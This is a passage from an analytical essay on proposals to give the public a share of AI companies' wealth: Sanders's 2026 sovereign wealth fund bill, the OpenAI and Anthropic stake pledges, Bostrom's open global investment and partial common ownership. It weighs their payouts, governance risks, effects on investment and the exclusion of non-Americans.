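Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would collect a tax in shares, which avoids the problem of measuring profit. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and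 other equipment inside them, or advanced robots. A company that also does other things would have 90 days to split off its AI business.

Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimated that the shares would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A 5% yearly dividend would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, it would be about $43 each.

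The bill allows Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on things like health care, education and housing. It does not guarantee anybody $1,000, because Americans would have no claim to a cheque until Congress voted for one.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. No payment may require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Private owners would hold the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to make any profit. The fund could choose to sell some shares, but the public would then own less than half.

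Sanders cites Alaska, whose fund has paid residents a dividend from oil money for decades. The bill's findings give the recent cheques as $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts Alaska's fund at more than $89 billion, or roughly $120,000 per resident. The 2025 cheque was less than 1% of that amount, because the state also uses the fund to pay for public services. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000 per American. If Congress paid out the same fraction as Alaska did in 2025, each American would get about $170.

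Norway's fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman, and invests in thousands of companies around the world. The country has thus spread its wealth from oil, which runs out, across many industries. Sanders's fund, by contrast, would keep all its wealth in one.

Oil also differs from AI in that Alaska's oil lies under Alaska, which is at least a reason for Alaskans to have first claim to it. The bill bases the public's claim on "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, code and conversations "spanning generations". This is mainly the claim from shared knowledge, with some of the claim from supplying data, and neither claim is limited to Americans.

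### Smaller stakes

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give "every citizen", including people who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, as AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reported. The company called its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and offered research grants to people who wanted to develop them.

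A more definite figure emerged in July. According to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026), Sam Altman had discussed offering the US government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a government-run fund. The table uses an assumed 5% yearly payout and the late-2026 values of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and SpaceX.

| What the fund holds | Value | Yearly payout | Per American | Per person worldwide |
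|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 | $0.38 |
| 5% of all four companies | $400 billion | $20 billion | $58 | $2.40 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $43 |

A $9 cheque is a token amount, and even $58 would replace little of a lost wage. But if AI companies became ten times as valuable, the $58 would become $580. A small stake is therefore more useful as insurance against a future in which AI's owners take most of the world's income than as a payment now.

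Anthropic announced its own fund on October 18, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, the company will commit 5% of its shares, and its board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline. Together with the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, about 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, those shares would be worth about $280 billion, much more than Altman's 5% of OpenAI.

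But the fund that owns the shares will be a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and when the company announced the fund, it had not settled how it would be governed. The money might go to charities or directly to "specific populations". This is generous and could do a lot of good, but until Anthropic specifies those populations, it meets at most an imperfect duty.

Elon Musk replied that he would rather give shares directly to the public, and promised one SpaceX share to every child in America. CNN's *Elon Musk says he will give a SpaceX share* valued the gift at about $10.7 billion, or $146 a child. Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) called such promises a "misdirect" because they do nothing about jobs or the lack of regulation. That criticism seems right for a single $146 share, though it would be too harsh for a gift large enough to live on.

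A more general weakness of individual shares is that a poor family with an urgent bill will usually sell them. RadicalxChange gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the state distributed shares in its enterprises to every citizen and well-connected buyers acquired them cheaply within weeks. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) supports personal accounts of technology stocks for adults. Such accounts could prevent quick sales by forbidding withdrawals for some years. A common fund also prevents quick sales, but it leaves people dependent on whoever runs it.

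### Letting everyone buy in

In 2025 Nick Bostrom suggested a model called open global investment, which needs no gift or special tax. Ordinary companies would develop the most advanced AI under their home government's regulation, and anyone in the world, including foreign governments and pension funds, could buy their shares. He thinks the model also offers some safety, because a dangerous step would need the support of both the company and the government.

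The public can already buy shares in SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, and Anthropic, which did so in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives Anthropic's closing price on November 20 as $88.91. At that price, one share would cost a person who lives on $3 a day about a month's income.

Shares in AI companies are quite good insurance for anyone who can afford enough of them. If AI takes over someone's work, those companies will probably be worth more, so the person's investment rises as their wage falls. But the people who most need the insurance can't buy it. Their governments could buy it for them, and $100 of shares per citizen would at least give a country a stake, though many poor countries would have to borrow the money or take it from clinics.

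Open investment sells people shares, so it doesn't pay any of the claims in the earlier sections. If a company owes the farmer something for endangering her, it cannot settle the debt by letting her buy its shares at the market price. Open investment also leaves founders and early investors with enormous fortunes, including any who made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answers that people invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating what they earned. He would accept higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra ten percentage points on gains above $1 trillion, but not rates near 100%. Under open investment, such taxes might raise money to pay other people's claims.

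### Owners who name their own price

RadicalxChange prefers a scheme called partial common ownership. A developer would set a price on each of its most capable models and pay a public fund a yearly fee proportional to that price. It would also have to sell the model to any authorized buyer who offered that price.

Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to its developer and the annual fee is 5% of the price the developer declares. If it declares the full $100 billion, it owes $5 billion a year. If it declares $60 billion, it saves $2 billion a year but risks having to sell the model for $40 billion less than it is worth. Underdeclaring pays only if the chance of a forced sale is below 5% a year, because 5% of $40 billion is $2 billion. The threat to buy therefore has to be believable. Taiwan used such a system for land from 1954 to 1977 with the state as the only possible buyer, and RadicalxChange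 argues that one buyer is enough if it has the money and follows clear rules.

If the models were worth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic are today, a 5% fee would raise about $130 billion a year, or $16 for each person on Earth, although the fee would make the models worth less to their owners. Unlike Paine's ground rent, which spared owners' improvements, this fee falls on everything in the model, including the engineers' work.

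Unlike land, a model can also be replaced or stolen. A developer that sold one would keep the engineers who built it and could train a better one within months, and every transfer of a model's files is another chance for somebody to steal them. RadicalxChange itself points out that the highest bidder will be whoever can get the most revenue out of the model, which may be what the public wants to prevent. In its fuller design, a public trust therefore owns the model permanently and licenses it only to operators that have passed a safety review. That is better, but most of the protection then comes from the safety review, which a government could require without the auction.

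### A public that profits from weak rules

If every American received a cheque from AI companies, Americans might stop wanting to restrain those companies. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* warned that the public would own "a profitable, but toxic, asset". Zuckerman suspects that developers like the idea of a wealth fund partly because it could protect them from regulation and competition. Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion worried that people paid as owners of AI might stop objecting to how companies use it.

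For an individual voter, the temptation would be modest. If a strict testing rule made AI companies 20% less valuable, a $1,000 cheque would fall to $800. At the earlier value of $1 million per life, she should accept the $200 loss if the rule cut her yearly chance of death by more than one in 5,000. Anyone who believed even a small part of what some developers' executives say about the danger would accept it.

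A government might be more tempted than its voters, because it would rely on the $350 billion a year. Sanders's bill tries to deal with this by having a seven-member commission vote the shares. The commission's stated goals include worker welfare and public safety, and the directors it appoints could put those goals ahead of profit without being sued for it. The public would hold half of each class of share, enough to block a shareholder decision that needs a majority but not to pass one alone.

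The commission may not use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. This is a sensible rule against price-fixing, but it could defeat much of the purpose. Developers say they can't slow down alone, and a joint pause in training might well count as coordination. Without an exception for safety, the rule could then stop the only body with votes in every big developer from doing what would help the farmer most.

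A president or party could also take over the commission. RadicalxChange's participants thought that funds like this become less trustworthy as they grow. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by leaders in Congress, no more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or wrongdoing. They would have to publish their votes every quarter and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. These are good protections on paper, but a single body would still have a say in every major AI company. The earlier worry about resource-rich states also applies, since a government with its own income from AI depends less on its taxpayers.

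Defenders of public stakes can fairly reply that private ownership concentrates power too. A single share gives Anthropic's founders a controlling vote on most matters. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". The most promising compromise may be to separate money from control. A public fund that swapped its AI shares for shares in thousands of ordinary companies, like those in Norway's portfolio, would have little reason to oppose a safety rule. A regulator with no budget at stake could then write the rule. The public would give up its votes in AI companies, so this works only if the regulator has real power.

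### Investment and inflated prices

The bill's tax on new shares would discourage investment more than one would expect from the headline figure. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with the fund and private owners holding half each, and it raises $10 billion by selling new shares. The fund is entitled to half of the new $110 billion value, or $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, so raising $10 billion has cost them $5 billion. Most companies would try to borrow instead, or would not expand. Congress could solve this by having the fund pay for half of any new investment.

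The $200 million threshold is also abrupt. A start-up with $199 million in receipts owes nothing, while one with $201 million gives up half of the company. In the earlier example, where investors put $1 billion into each of ten companies and lost nine, the tenth would have to be worth $20 billion instead of $10 billion for them to break even. Brackets like those in the Windfall Clause would do less harm.

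How much it matters if a tax slows investment depends on what one thinks of the technology. Slower investment harms patients waiting for a cure, but may benefit everyone exposed to the risk. Someone who wants developers to slow down can hardly object to a tax because it might have that effect, although a tax that falls equally on careful and reckless labs is a clumsy way to slow them.

Critics also say that AI shares are overpriced. Sanders told AP that "we're not going to lose any money" even if the bubble bursts. He is right in the sense that the public would pay nothing for its shares, but families who had come to rely on the cheque could still lose income. If the public had owned half of Anthropic, it would have lost $175 billion on paper, half the fund's planned yearly payout, as the share price fell in the two weeks after the first day of trading. The bill softens such swings by averaging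 the fund's value over the year, but it can't prevent a long decline.

Zuckerman reports that economists on the left and right have made a different objection to wealth funds that buy their assets. The American government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow the money. This is a strong objection to buying AI shares near their peak. It also applies to open global investment, but not to shares taken as a tax.

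### One country's dividend

Better drafting could meet all the objections so far. The harder problem is that Sanders's bill and OpenAI's proposal pay only Americans or "citizens" for something they attribute to all of humanity. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, AI's wealth "must benefit humanity". A Nigerian novelist whose books trained the models would get nothing, as under Raghavan and Schneier's dividend.

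An American could reply that no other legislature can tax these companies so heavily, and that a senator answers to his own voters. Those points explain the bill, but they don't justify leaving the farmer out, just as an executor can't leave out heirs because they live far away.

How much a person would get from a fair division of the $350 billion depends on why she is owed it. If the money is everyone's inheritance, each person's share is $43, about two weeks' income for someone on $3 a day. If it is for people in need, the poorest tenth of humanity could have about $430 each, which would raise a $3-a-day income by nearly 40%, and an American office worker would get nothing. If it is payment for risk, each person's sum would depend on how much danger the companies put her in. That sum would shrink as the companies became safer, while a dividend tied to share prices might grow.

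Congress could also split the money between Americans and the world's poorest tenth. If Americans kept half, they would get about $510 each, and the other $175 billion would provide more than $210 for each person in the poorest tenth. The earlier sections don't establish that half is the right fraction, but keeping everything is much harder to defend than keeping half.

### Where the proposals stand

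Nobody in the United States had enacted any of this by December 2026. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, a June report in CPA Practice Advisor, described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Republicans lose control in January, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders will have to introduce his again. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Democrats will have difficulty passing AI legislation generally, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

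Trump has spoken favorably of a public share. In June he said that AI companies should be "giving back something to the public" and that a government stake would be almost "a partnership with the American public". When asked in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late November he said it was "probably not too late" to take part of the chipmaker Nvidia, though Mint reported no decision. His government has already taken stakes in other companies, including 9.9% of Intel in August 2025. He did not specify in any of these remarks how the public would receive the money.

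Nearly seven in ten Americans support making AI companies transfer some of their gains, according to *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026). But they may worry more about AI's pace and its effect on jobs than about money. In an AP-NORC poll that Mother Jones cites, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to prioritize protecting jobs from it.

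In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has suggested a National AI Dividend Fund, which would expand the existing Sovereign AI Fund. It is not a government bill. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) wants the public to receive a share whenever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private value. He cites a King's College London poll in which only 7% of the British public expected the benefits of AI to be shared fairly, and he fears that resentment will slow the technology's spread.

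Byrne's version has a clearer basis than Sanders's. Developers need electricity, and about 315 British data-centre projects have applied to connect to the grid. Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033. A government that moves a company up that queue gives it something valuable and can reasonably ask for shares in return. This is an investor's claim, so it covers only countries with something to invest and excludes the farmer's country, whose government has no spare electricity to offer.
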